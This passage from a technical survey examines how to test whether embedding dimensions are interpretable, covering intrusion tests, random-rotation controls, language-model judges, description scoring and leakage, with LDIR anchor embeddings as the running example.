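| Rotated with varimax (κ near 0) | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Rotated with factor parsimony (κ = 1) | 1.300 | 1.102 |

Rotation raised the ratio in every case, but only slightly when κ was 1. That makes sense, because a theme needs several words with large values on the same dimension, and the second sum penalises this. Randomly chosen examples also look better after rotation. One dimension of the rotated skip-gram vectors has the top words "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". Unlike Zobnin's score, the average ratio changes under rotation, so it can at least distinguish one set of axes from another.

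This measure is less suitable for comparing different embeddings. Sparse vectors, the kind Faruqui and colleagues proposed, scored below the dense ones they were meant to improve on. This may reflect geometry more than meaning. Two sparse vectors often share few non-zero dimensions, so their distance is close to 1 even for related words, and the ratio of two such distances is also close to 1.

The formula also scores the words with the same vectors used to select them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, calls this problematic because distance is directly related to how the top words were chosen. For example, suppose all vectors have length 1, and the top five words each have the value 0.6 on a dimension but nothing else in common. Each pair then has a cosine of 0.36 and a distance of 0.64. An unrelated intruder with the value 0 is at distance 1, so the ratio is 1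 / 0.64, or 1.56. This nearly equals the best result in the table, even though nobody has checked whether the words share a theme. With values of 0.3, the ratio would be only 1.10.

Park, Bak and Oh report that dimensions whose top words have larger absolute values also have higher ratios, with a correlation of about 0.85 for parsimax. They conclude that larger values mean higher interpretability. Part of that correlation follows from the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that readers find those dimensions easier to interpret. The ratio is informative if cosines match people's sense of which words are related, but the study has no human results, so it is unclear what human accuracy a ratio of 1.6 corresponds to.

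Yamagiwa and colleagues later used the same formula, with almost the same rules, in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023). They drew ten random intruders per axis, where Park, Bak and Oh drew three. Using more intruders makes the average depend less on which ones are drawn, but does not remove the circularity.

### A random rotation as the control

Comparing an intrusion test score with chance shows whether the top items on a dimension belong together, but not whether the embedding's own axes are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. In a good embedding, items far out in the same direction are likely to be related, whatever the direction, so even an arbitrary axis could pass the test.

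A random rotation tests whether the score depends on the embedding's original axes or would be similar with any axes in the same space. The researcher fills a square matrix with random numbers, adjusts its columns until they have length 1 and are at right angles, and multiplies every embedding by the result. All the cosines between embeddings stay the same, so the space is as good as before, but the new axes are arbitrary. The same judges then take the same test on the rotated dimensions without knowing which version they are seeing. The researcher needs several random matrices to measure how much the score varies by chance.

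If the original axes score 70% and the random ones 40%, the 30-point difference is due to the axes. If both score 70%, the embedding has coherent neighbourhoods, but its dimensions are no more meaningful than random directions. If both score no better than guessing, the judges cannot find themes along single directions.

The results for word vectors suggest that the baseline may be well above chance. The original skip-gram dimensions scored 1.258, where chance is 1, and they are roughly a random set if skip-gram training barely favours particular axes. But Park, Bak and Oh did not test a random rotation, so it remains unknown how much of the ratio any set of axes in the same space would produce. On a different measure, de Varda and colleagues found that the axes of language models did only slightly better than randomly rotated ones.

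For LDIR, the researcher has to rotate the lists of 500 similarities, because rotating the encoder's space would not change them. The values don't need to be centred first, because subtracting a dimension's average does not change how the texts rank on it. No published intrusion test of text embeddings seems to use this control.

### Replacing the human judge

Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge in this test. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined how well this works for the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activations of a small language model, SmolLM2, rather than on text embeddings. For each feature, they showed the judge five 32-token passages, four that activated the feature and one intruder that did not. They highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active in the four passages,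 and random tokens in the intruder.

The researchers themselves took the test for 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth by activation. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, so the features that were easy for people were usually easy for the model too. The model usually scored lower than the researchers, so it probably was not relying on patterns too subtle for a human reader.

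Agreement with the human scores varied by model, from a correlation of 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 27% of the intruders. All these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may well agree better. The human data are also limited. Two people's scores correlated at 0.87 on 40 features, but with only three to five attempts per feature, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

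Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper method in which a small sentence encoder takes the judge's place. It embeds a set of passages that activate the feature, a set that do not, and one further passage q of each kind. For an activating q, the score is

Δ = average cosine of q with the activating passages − average cosine of q with the others

If the feature has a clear theme, Δ should be positive. For a q that does not activate the feature, they reverse the subtraction. They then use these values to measure how well the encoder separates the two kinds of passage, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most results were close to 0.5, and even the highest activations gave only 0.64 to 0.70. The correlation with human scores was 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder represents the whole passage even when only one or two tokens activate the feature. This weakness might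 matter less for text embeddings, because their values describe whole texts.

In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) used a simpler question, asking Claude Opus 4.7 whether the top ten words of each feature all shared a category. The features came from a small BERT model they trained with a vocabulary of 2,000 words, each represented by 256 non-negative values. In one version of the model, an added training objective encouraged words with high values on the same feature to lie close together, and did the same for features active for the same word.

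In the first training run, Claude judged 81 of the 256 features interpretable with the added objective and none without it; the averages over five runs were 87.6 and 0. A check without a language model gave similar results. For each feature, Gaukstad and colleagues looked for a word whose 20 nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding overlapped with the feature's top 20 words. More than half of the words overlapped for about 77 features with the objective and for one without it. Adding the objective lowered the trained model's accuracy at predicting hidden words only from 53.3% to 52.4%.

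Gaukstad and colleagues say that the model's counts should be taken "with a grain of salt", and the zero in particular depends on a strict rule. They add that a looser rule would make nearly all the features in their own model interpretable. Under the strict rule, one feature in the comparison model counted as a failure even though eight of its top ten words are place names. The other two are "moving" and "located". This feature would probably get a middling score in an intrusion test, because its top five words are "scotland", "moving", "australia", "wales" and "cardiff", and the judge would often have to choose between "moving" and the real intruder.

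A yes/no verdict also can't be checked against a right answer, as a judge's choice in an intrusion test can. Claude accepted a feature with the words "turned", "sold", "cut", "passed" and "dropped" under the label "past action verbs", which a reader might consider a weak theme. Of the 81 features, 11 are about numbers and 8 are about years, so there are well under 81 distinct meanings.

Automatic measures can reverse people's rankings. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students completed 330 intrusion tasks, each with four top words and one intruder. The researchers also calculated C_V coherence, a popular measure based on how often a topic's top words occur near one another in the corpus.

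| Topic model | C_V coherence | Accuracy of people in the intrusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72 to 0.80 (highest) | 69% (lowest) |
| BERTopic | 0.52 to 0.62 (second lowest) | 90% (highest) |

Top2Vec scored best on the automatic measure and worst in the students' evaluation, while BERTopic's results were nearly the reverse. The ranges for individual models were wide, so the order of the models between these two is uncertain. The researchers suspect that co-occurrence measures are less reliable in specialised fields with technical vocabulary. Legal and medical embeddings could have the same problem.

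The score also depends partly on the intruder. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues matched the intruder's average frequency to that of the top words, so that people could not spot it by its rarity. They later found that people did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the top words (correlation −0.145). Correcting for this did not change the ranking of the models, but they recommend controlling the similarity in advance, because otherwise one embedding could score higher than another just by getting easier intruders.

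They also devised a test for whether two dimensions have the same theme, a fault that the intrusion test cannot detect. People see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this test. People agreed with one another much less than in the intrusion test, partly because the researchers had chosen the most similar pairs of topics. In LDIR, this test would suit the two anchors about slot antennas, since a reader might well take their top texts for a single group.

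### Both ends of a dimension

Topic models have no negative values, so testing their top words is enough. A dense dimension can also have strongly negative values, which matter as much to the cosine as positive ones. If two texts both have −0.8 on a dimension, it contributes as much to their cosine as if both had 0.8. Reversing the sign of a dimension in every vector also leaves all cosines unchanged, so training can determine arbitrarily which end is the top. A test of only the top end therefore misses the texts at the other end.

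Park, Bak and Oh calculated the distance ratio for both ends of each dimension. For skip-gram vectors rotated with parsimax, the ratio averaged 1.596 for the highest values and 1.499 for the lowest. But the two ratios had a correlation of −0.73, so a dimension with one clear end tended to have one unclear one. For example, one dimension has "october", "july", "april", "september" and "june" at the negative end, and "criticizes", "excelled", "tended", "much" and "criticized" at the positive end. This dimension would fail a test that used only the words with the highest values, although its lowest values pick out the months.

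They suggest choosing the better end of each dimension, which raises the average ratio to 2.442. However, they treat the end with larger absolute values as the better one, and larger values raise the ratio by arithmetic alone. Choosing the better of two results would also raise the average on random axes. A report should therefore give results for both ends separately, or apply the same selection to a randomly rotated embedding.

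The standard rule for choosing intruders also causes problems on signed dimensions, because the lower half of the ranking includes the negative end. On another of the rotated dimensions, the top words are "years", "month", "weeks", "days" and "decades", and the lowest include "ago". If "ago" were the intruder, many people would miss it, because words from the two ends often occur together. Taking intruders from near zero would avoid this, and a separate test could measure whether people can tell the two ends apart.

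In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata applied the same separation to neurons inside language models, arguing that most are understandable if one treats their positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are for neurons, not the dimensions of a text embedding, and Cammarata presents them as rough. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

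The neuron research also shows a limit of judging a dimension by its top items. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A judge who saw only the texts about passwords and Scripture might find no theme, though the neuron contributes the same thing each time. Likewise, whether two texts look related does not affect their contribution on an embedding dimension.

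### Values in the middle

Researchers who study neurons have reason to concentrate on extreme activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of one type of neuron activation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This does not hold for every model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, for the same rise in error, models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, and the smaller models needed larger shares.

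Ignoring the middle values is even harder to justify for an anchor-based embedding, because most of its values are in the middle and all of them are used to compute the cosine. In the comparison of the entity recognition and antenna titles, for instance, the anchor about learners' emotions had middling values but contributed 18% of the four-anchor total. The reader cannot explain that part of the score if only the highest values have a clear meaning.

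Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten equal-sized groups, from weakest to strongest, and took all four activating passages from the same group. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the features with the clearest themes, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower groups as well.

The intruder test is harder with dense embeddings. Most of a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on any one passage, so a researcher can always find an intruder with a value of zero. On an anchor dimension, every text has some similarity to the anchor, so the intruder can only be a text with a different degree of similarity, such as 0.35 among texts at 0.55.

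Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test in which all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the weakest group and the other four passages came from the strongest. When the four came from a weak group, the model never did better than chance. Its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder was the strong one, perhaps because a passage with an obvious theme looks like the best example of the feature. Activation strength therefore carried some meaning, but the model could detect it only when the other four passages were strong examples.

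If anchors behave in the same way, people will recognise what the texts at the top of a dimension have in common but find no theme among the texts in the middle. A reader could not then tell from a middle value what the text is about, even though "moderately similar to this anchor" would still be an accurate description. A test of LDIR should therefore report accuracy for each tenth of the values, rather than one average over the top items.

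### From words to whole texts

Paulo and Belrose's passages are the closest published step towards testing whole texts, but their highlighting cannot be used here because an embedding has one value per dimension for the entire text, which leaves no token to mark. The judge therefore has to work out which of a text's many properties the dimension reflects. Five texts may share a subject, genre, tone or length, and an intruder can stand out for a reason unrelated to the dimension. Matching the intruder to the other texts in length, language and format would remove some of these misleading differences, as matching word frequency does in tests with words.

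Repeated material can also distort the test. If a web collection contains several copies of one press release, they will rank highest on some dimension, and anyone could spot an intruder among them. Removing near-duplicates first would prevent this. For anchor-based embeddings, the anchor also has to be removed, because its similarity to itself is 1 and it would always rank first. The result will still depend on how many texts in the collection closely match the anchor.

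Reading texts takes far longer than reading words. With five passages of 32 tokens per attempt, ten attempts on each of LDIR's 500 anchors would come to 800,000 tokens, about the length of several novels. A sensible approach would be to have a language model judge every dimension and people judge a random sample, so that the researcher can check how well they agree on the texts being studied. A distance formula would take even less work, but it needs an independent encoder. This is because the texts that score highest on an LDIR anchor are by definition its nearest neighbours in AnglE, so measuring their coherence with AnglE would largely repeat the selection.

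The top-scoring texts on an LDIR dimension might seem to share a meaning because they are the nearest neighbours of its anchor text, and the nearest neighbours of almost any text are likely to have something in common. Random anchors could then do just as well, so they would make a useful second control alongside the random rotation. LDIR may even do worse than random anchors, because it chooses its anchors by farthest point sampling, which favours remote texts with few close neighbours. The top texts for an anchor like the story about chest pains and a pregnancy test could be about illness, pregnancy or personal confessions, and a judge might not see what connects them.

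## Testing whether a dimension's description predicts its values

An intrusion test shows whether the top texts on a dimension have something in common, but a reader also needs to be able to estimate a new text's value. Description scoring tests whether a description of the dimension makes this possible. Someone writes the description, and a judge uses only that description to predict the values of texts the writer did not use. The closer the predictions are to the actual values, the better the description.

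### Scoring predictions of real values

For real values, the natural score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(vᵢ − v̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here vᵢ is the actual value of text i, pᵢ is the judge's prediction, and v̄ and p̄ are their averages. The judge can use any scale, because adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number leaves r unchanged. The table gives an invented example for the description "recognising names in text".

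| New text | Actual value | Prediction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds place names in news reports | 0.75 | 9 |
| Extracting chemical compounds from patents | 0.60 | 4 |
| A history of English surnames | 0.45 | 5 |
| A recipe for onion soup | 0.40 | 1 |
| A design for a radio antenna | 0.35 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.90, although the judge put the surnames above the compounds.

Many other scores compare two lists of yes/no labels. Intersection over union (IoU), for example, divides the number of texts with a yes in both lists by the number with a yes in at least one. To use it here, the researcher must choose one threshold for the values and another for the predictions. With thresholds of 0.5 and 5, each list has two yes labels, but they share only the first text, so the IoU is 1/3. With thresholds of 0.42 and 4, the same predictions give an IoU of 1, because the first three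 texts get a yes in both lists. These lower thresholds also discard the difference between 0.75 and 0.45, which affects the cosine.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one scheme. Each method uses a formula to compare a unit's activations with labels or predictions that follow from the unit's description. The units are mostly neurons in vision and language models, but the scheme covers any number computed from an input, so it also applies to embedding dimensions.

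### Which scores notice a bad description

Oikarinen and colleagues begin with six pictures, three of which show dogs or cats, and a neuron that responds only to pets. The description "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Of the three descriptions, only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

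They turned this into two tests that any measure should pass. The missing labels test starts from the correct labels and changes each yes to a no with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random yes labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. In both tests, a measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both real and simulated. Five of 18 measures passed.

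| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), area under the precision-recall curve |
| Missed labels that were missing | Precision, difference in average activation, and two others |
| Missed labels that were extra | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC (area under the ROC curve), Pearson correlation on a sample weighted towards top activations |
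| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |
| Mixed results | Two less common measures |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If only one text in 1,000 fits a description, removing half of the yes labels halves the IoU but lowers the accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, a drop too small to count. A second experiment tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function was already known. Pearson correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of a perfect 1, and Spearman correlation did worst, scoring 0.09.

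Two of these results need caution when applied to anchors. Cosine similarity passed, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. In the five-text example, the cosine between predictions and values is 0.92. A judge who gave every text the same prediction would get 0.96, because all the values are positive and fairly close together. The Pearson correlation is undefined for constant predictions, so that judge would get no score.

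Spearman correlation may work better for anchors than for neurons, since the neuron tests used yes/no labels and a judge of anchors would give graded predictions. But part of the problem would remain, because most texts have little to do with any one anchor, and Spearman correlation gives the order of two irrelevant texts, scored 0.36 and 0.37, as much weight as the order of two relevant ones. It suits STS better because the sentence pairs there cover the whole range of similarity.

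Some studies save effort by taking half of their sample from the texts with the highest activations. Pearson correlation failed the extra labels test on such samples, because they contain too few of the ordinary texts that would show that a description is too broad.

### Labelled categories and polar scales

Before language models could act as judges, researchers compared dimensions with ready-made lists. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues built SEMCAT, a set of 6,559 words in 110 categories such as sciences, cooking and cars. For dimension i and category j, their interpretability score is

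ISᵢⱼ = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

where Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, nⱼ is their number, and Vᵢ(λnⱼ) is the set of λnⱼ words at one end of the dimension. A dimension's score is its highest over both ends and all categories, and the embedding's score is the average.

With λ set to 5, a category of 91 words (the average size) is compared with the 455 words at each end of a dimension. If 18 of the category's words are among the 455 at one end, the score is about 20. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, less than 1% of the category would be there by chance, but taking the best match across 110 categories and both ends raises the score. Random vectors averaged 5.1 and GloVe's 12.0, so GloVe's dimensions matched the categories only a little better than noise. An embedding that Şenel and colleagues built from the categories themselves scored 71.3, which is expected because the same lists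 supplied both the dimensions and the test. A follow-up, *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), avoided this overlap by taking its concepts from Roget's Thesaurus and using SEMCAT only to measure the result. It also added an intrusion test with people.

POLAR, a method from 2020, gives dimensions a description from the start by placing words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, extended it to separate senses of a word, so that "right" as a direction and "right" as correct belong to different scales. They average a language model's vectors for each sense over example sentences and subtract one pole's vector from the other's to get the direction aᵢ of scale i. A word's values p₁ to pₙ are then the weights that rebuild its original vector x:

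x = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

With 1,763 scales and vectors of only 768 dimensions, many sets of weights can reproduce a word's vector, and the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. A word's value on one scale therefore depends on which other scales are present. If the only scale gives a word the value 1, adding an exact duplicate gives the word 0.5 on each, although the first scale's description has not changed.

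Engler and colleagues also showed people a sample of common words, each with its five strongest scales mixed with five random weak ones, and asked them to choose the five that described the word best. Participants chose the strongest scale 88% of the time, against 50% by chance, and all five strongest scales 9% of the time, against 0.4% by chance. This is good evidence that the strongest scales are usually relevant, but telling strong scales from weak ones is easier than predicting a value. For example, Engler and colleagues report that "doctor" lies far towards "guilty" on the scale from innocent to guilty, which a reader who knew only the names of the two poles would not have predicted. The reason may be that guilty doctors make more interesting stories than innocent ones.

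### Comparing whole distributions

Counting the category words at the ends of a dimension misses categories whose words cluster elsewhere. On one GloVe dimension, Şenel and colleagues found that car words averaged −0.08, close to the average of −0.04 for the whole vocabulary. But the car words had a standard deviation of only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary, so they formed a narrow band in the middle. A measure that compares whole distributions can detect such a cluster.

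Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, offer a measure of this kind for neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They sort texts or words by concept, estimate the distribution fᵢ of a neuron's values for each of the k concepts, and calculate

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. For example, suppose values are only "high" or "low", and 80% of sports articles but 20% of business articles are high. M is then half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so D = √0.28, or about 0.53.

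For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score on a set of news articles rose from 0.37 for the model's own neurons to 0.71 for the features of a large sparse autoencoder. On texts labelled by emotion, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.45. Some of the gain may arise because Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept, so a feature active on a single text would get the top score. An anchor dimension could not benefit from this rule, because every text has a value on it.

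The measure D suits dense values because it needs no threshold, and an anchor would score well if antenna papers, language papers and recipes occupied different ranges on it. However, D does not use the dimension's description. Swapping the descriptions of two dimensions would leave both of their D scores unchanged, so D can supplement a description score but cannot replace it.

### When successful prediction proves little

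In related research, researchers train a regression to predict the properties of things from their word embeddings, and take success as evidence that the embeddings encode those properties. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that this inference is unsafe. They mapped embeddings from the language model BERT to three sets of human-readable properties, called feature norms, then repeated the experiment with the features shuffled. They also mapped each set of features to itself to find the highest score the method could reach.

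| Feature norms (score) | Real features | Ceiling | Shuffled features | Ceiling when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1 over the top ten features) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan (F1 over the top ten features) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder (Spearman) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The shuffled features scored between a third and two fifths as high as the real ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the scores as nearly the same. The embeddings therefore probably contain information about the properties, but a correlation of 0.30 with shuffled features shows how misleading a raw score can be. In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced each concept's correct superordinate category with a random one, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the fall may also be small because they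 left all the other features intact.

Description scoring avoids one source of such artefacts because it does not train a regression on the answers, but it still needs a control. Some texts may be moderately similar to almost every anchor, perhaps because their content is general, and a judge who predicts high values for these texts would get a positive correlation on any dimension. The researcher can check for this by giving the judge descriptions of other dimensions. Only the amount by which the correlation is higher with the right description than with the wrong ones is evidence that the description helps.

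### What an anchor lets a reader predict

An anchor's description is exact by construction, so anyone who runs AnglE can predict every value. The description score is therefore informative only if the judge has to estimate the similarity of the two texts by reading them, without using AnglE.

The STS results give some reason to expect that a judge could predict a dimension's values from its anchor, because AnglE's cosines have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.86 with people's ratings of sentence pairs. But those pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Most texts would be unrelated to any given anchor, so a judge would often have to guess which of two texts AnglE places closer to it. No published study seems to have run this test on LDIR.

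A reader can understand a dimension's description and still predict its value wrongly. Tang and colleagues used a note about lung cancer to compare QIME with LDIR-500. Each dimension of LDIR-500 measures a text's similarity to one of 500 anchor texts, one of which is a horoscope for Cancer. A reader would surely predict a low value for the horoscope dimension, but it had the third highest value of the 500, possibly because the note and the horoscope both contain the word "cancer".

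This is a single example selected by a competitor of LDIR. QIME's questions come from a medical corpus, whereas LDIR's anchors come from a general one, so medical anchors might have produced better matches. The numbers are also not comparable across systems, because they are cosines for LDIR, classifier outputs for CQG-MBQA and relevance scores for QIME. Despite its odd anchors, LDIR performed almost as well as the best version of QIME on the biomedical sentence pairs in the same study, with a Spearman correlation of 79.3 compared with 79.7.

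### What 0.53 against 0.50 can mean

The clinical note's highest and third highest values, 0.532 and 0.497, are only 0.035 apart. Whether a gap this small is meaningful depends on how the values on each dimension are distributed. In GloVe embeddings, Şenel and colleagues found that words for jobs had similar averages on two dimensions, 0.38 and 0.44. But the average for all words was 0.37 on the first dimension and −0.05 on the second, so only the second distinguished job words from words in general.

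The same could happen with anchors. If texts average 0.50 on one anchor and 0.30 on another, 0.53 on the first is ordinary and 0.50 on the second is high. Comparing two texts on a single anchor is safer, but interpreting the difference requires knowing how much values on that anchor vary. For example, if the values are normally distributed with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a text at 0.53 is in the top 0.5% and one at 0.50 is in the top 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 0.15, they are in the top 19% and the top 25%, and the difference between them hardly matters.

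Small gaps can be informative when all the values lie close together. Engler and colleagues subtract the average word vector from every vector for a similar reason, so that zero means neutral. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) used cosine similarity to compare written survey answers with five anchor statements, one for each point of a rating scale. The highest and lowest of an answer's five cosines typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10. For one lukewarm answer, they ranged from 0.812 to 0.895, and the highest was for the correct, middle rating. Across 69 test answers, a method that used these gaps matched the expected rating about two thirds of the time and came within one point 91% of the time.

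On that scale, 0.03 would be between a third and three fifths of the range. LDIR's anchors cover many subjects, so their values vary more, from 0.36 to 0.76 for the title on entity recognition. Vera Pichardo stretches each answer's five cosines so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This would be risky for LDIR, because some anchor would get a 1 even if none was relevant. Giving each value's percentile among a large collection of texts would help readers more, provided the collection is stated.

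### Finer relatedness scores

Similarity to a text is a broad description because texts can be similar in subject, tone or grammar. To narrow the description, Wang and colleagues compared the text with 200 anchors using four encoders, each trained on a different task: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, rating similarity of meaning, detecting sentiment, or deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The combined results give 800 dimensions, each with a description such as "similar to this anchor in sentiment".

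| Embedding | STS12 | STS13 | STS14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIR-200, ordinary | 79.28 | 82.16 | 80.96 | 80.80 |
| CQG-MBQA | 69.21 | 80.19 | 73.91 | 74.44 |
| LDIR, finer scores | 57.88 | 67.33 | 58.96 | 61.39 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 59.40 | 63.19 | 57.68 | 60.09 |

With the finer scores, the result was about 19 points lower than that of ordinary LDIR-200 and well below that of CQG-MBQA. Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between performance and interpretability. The test is hard for this design because people rated the sentence pairs for overall meaning, and a quarter of the dimensions now concern grammar. The encoders also changed, so the narrower descriptions may not explain the whole drop.

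Wang and colleagues say that the finer scores are more interpretable, but they did not measure this. A description score could test the claim. If judges predicted similarity in sentiment no better than they predicted overall similarity, the embedding would have lost quality without becoming easier to interpret.

### Leakage

A description can predict a dimension's value fairly well and still leave out information in the exact number. This is called leakage, and most evidence for it comes from concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts from an input, such as "bone spurs present" from an X-ray, and then predict a label from the concepts alone.

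In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) graded arthritis in knee X-rays with models that predicted a single concept from the image, then the grade from that concept. When they trained the two stages together, the error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 across ten concepts. With the concept's true value as input, the error was 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted values were more useful than the true ones, so they must have carried information beyond the concept. Training the first stage separately brought the errors close to those with the true values, which suggested that joint training caused this.

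*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage even without joint training. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always no and could not help distinguish odd from even. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a classifier given the predicted probabilities of the two concepts was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance depends partly on which other digit the image shows.

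The same can happen with text. Suppose a system gives graded answers to "Is it about health?" for a collection with equal numbers of four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | True answer | Graded answer | Answer with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health research | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Health advice | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Other research | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other advice | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The true answer does not distinguish research from advice, but the graded answer always does. If a system used this dimension to find research papers, the explanation "because it is about health" would be wrong.

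*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for this. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ* its true value, y the label and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, y is whether the text is research. The graded answer removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty and the true answer removes none, so the leakage is 1. With the threshold it is 0. A companion score measures what the predicted concepts reveal about one another beyond what their true values do.

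Mutual information is hard to estimate when the values are real numbers. If every text in a small sample has a different value, the value seems to identify the label perfectly, even if there is no pattern. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another approach, which trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones and compares their F1 scores. A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, which scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead.

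Thresholds reduce leakage but do not always remove it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), thresholds brought accuracy back to nearly 0.5 on data whose concepts were designed to be uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random boundaries, can together capture a lot of information about the data.

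Anchors raise the same concern. If x is a text's AnglE vector, scaled to length 1, and the rows of a matrix A are the anchors' vectors, also of length 1, the text's list of similarities is s = Ax. With 1,024 linearly independent anchors, A would have an inverse, and x = A⁻¹s would recover the direction of the original vector exactly, even if the anchors were random strings. LDIR's 500 anchors recover only part of the vector, but that part also does not depend on whether anyone understands them. Good benchmark scores for LDIR are therefore weak evidence that its dimensions' stated meanings account for those scores.

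How much an anchor leaks depends on how it is described. The description "AnglE's similarity to this text" covers the whole value, so nothing can leak. "About slot antennas" covers much less, and is closer to what a reader would understand the dimension to mean. Calculating a leakage score would require a true value for each text, which could be people's ratings of its similarity to the anchor. Binarising LDIR-500 removes the exact values and lowers its STS score, but this drop does not measure leakage, because degrees of similarity are part of what an anchor should record.

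## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the embedding

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the embedding or the score. This is easy to achieve for the last step of the calculation. The inner product of two LDIR-500 embeddings is the sum of 500 contributions, one per dimension. Dividing each contribution by the product of the vectors' lengths gives parts that add up to the cosine.

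AnglE, the encoder LDIR is built on, would pass the same check because its 1,024 contributions also add up to its score, even though none of its dimensions has a stated meaning. A complete list of contributions therefore doesn't distinguish anchors from black-box dimensions, so testing faithfulness requires checking where the values come from.

### What anchor values leave unexplained

The title about entity recognition has a value of 0.5312 on the anchor about learners' emotions. If AnglE's vectors have length 1, that value is itself an inner product:

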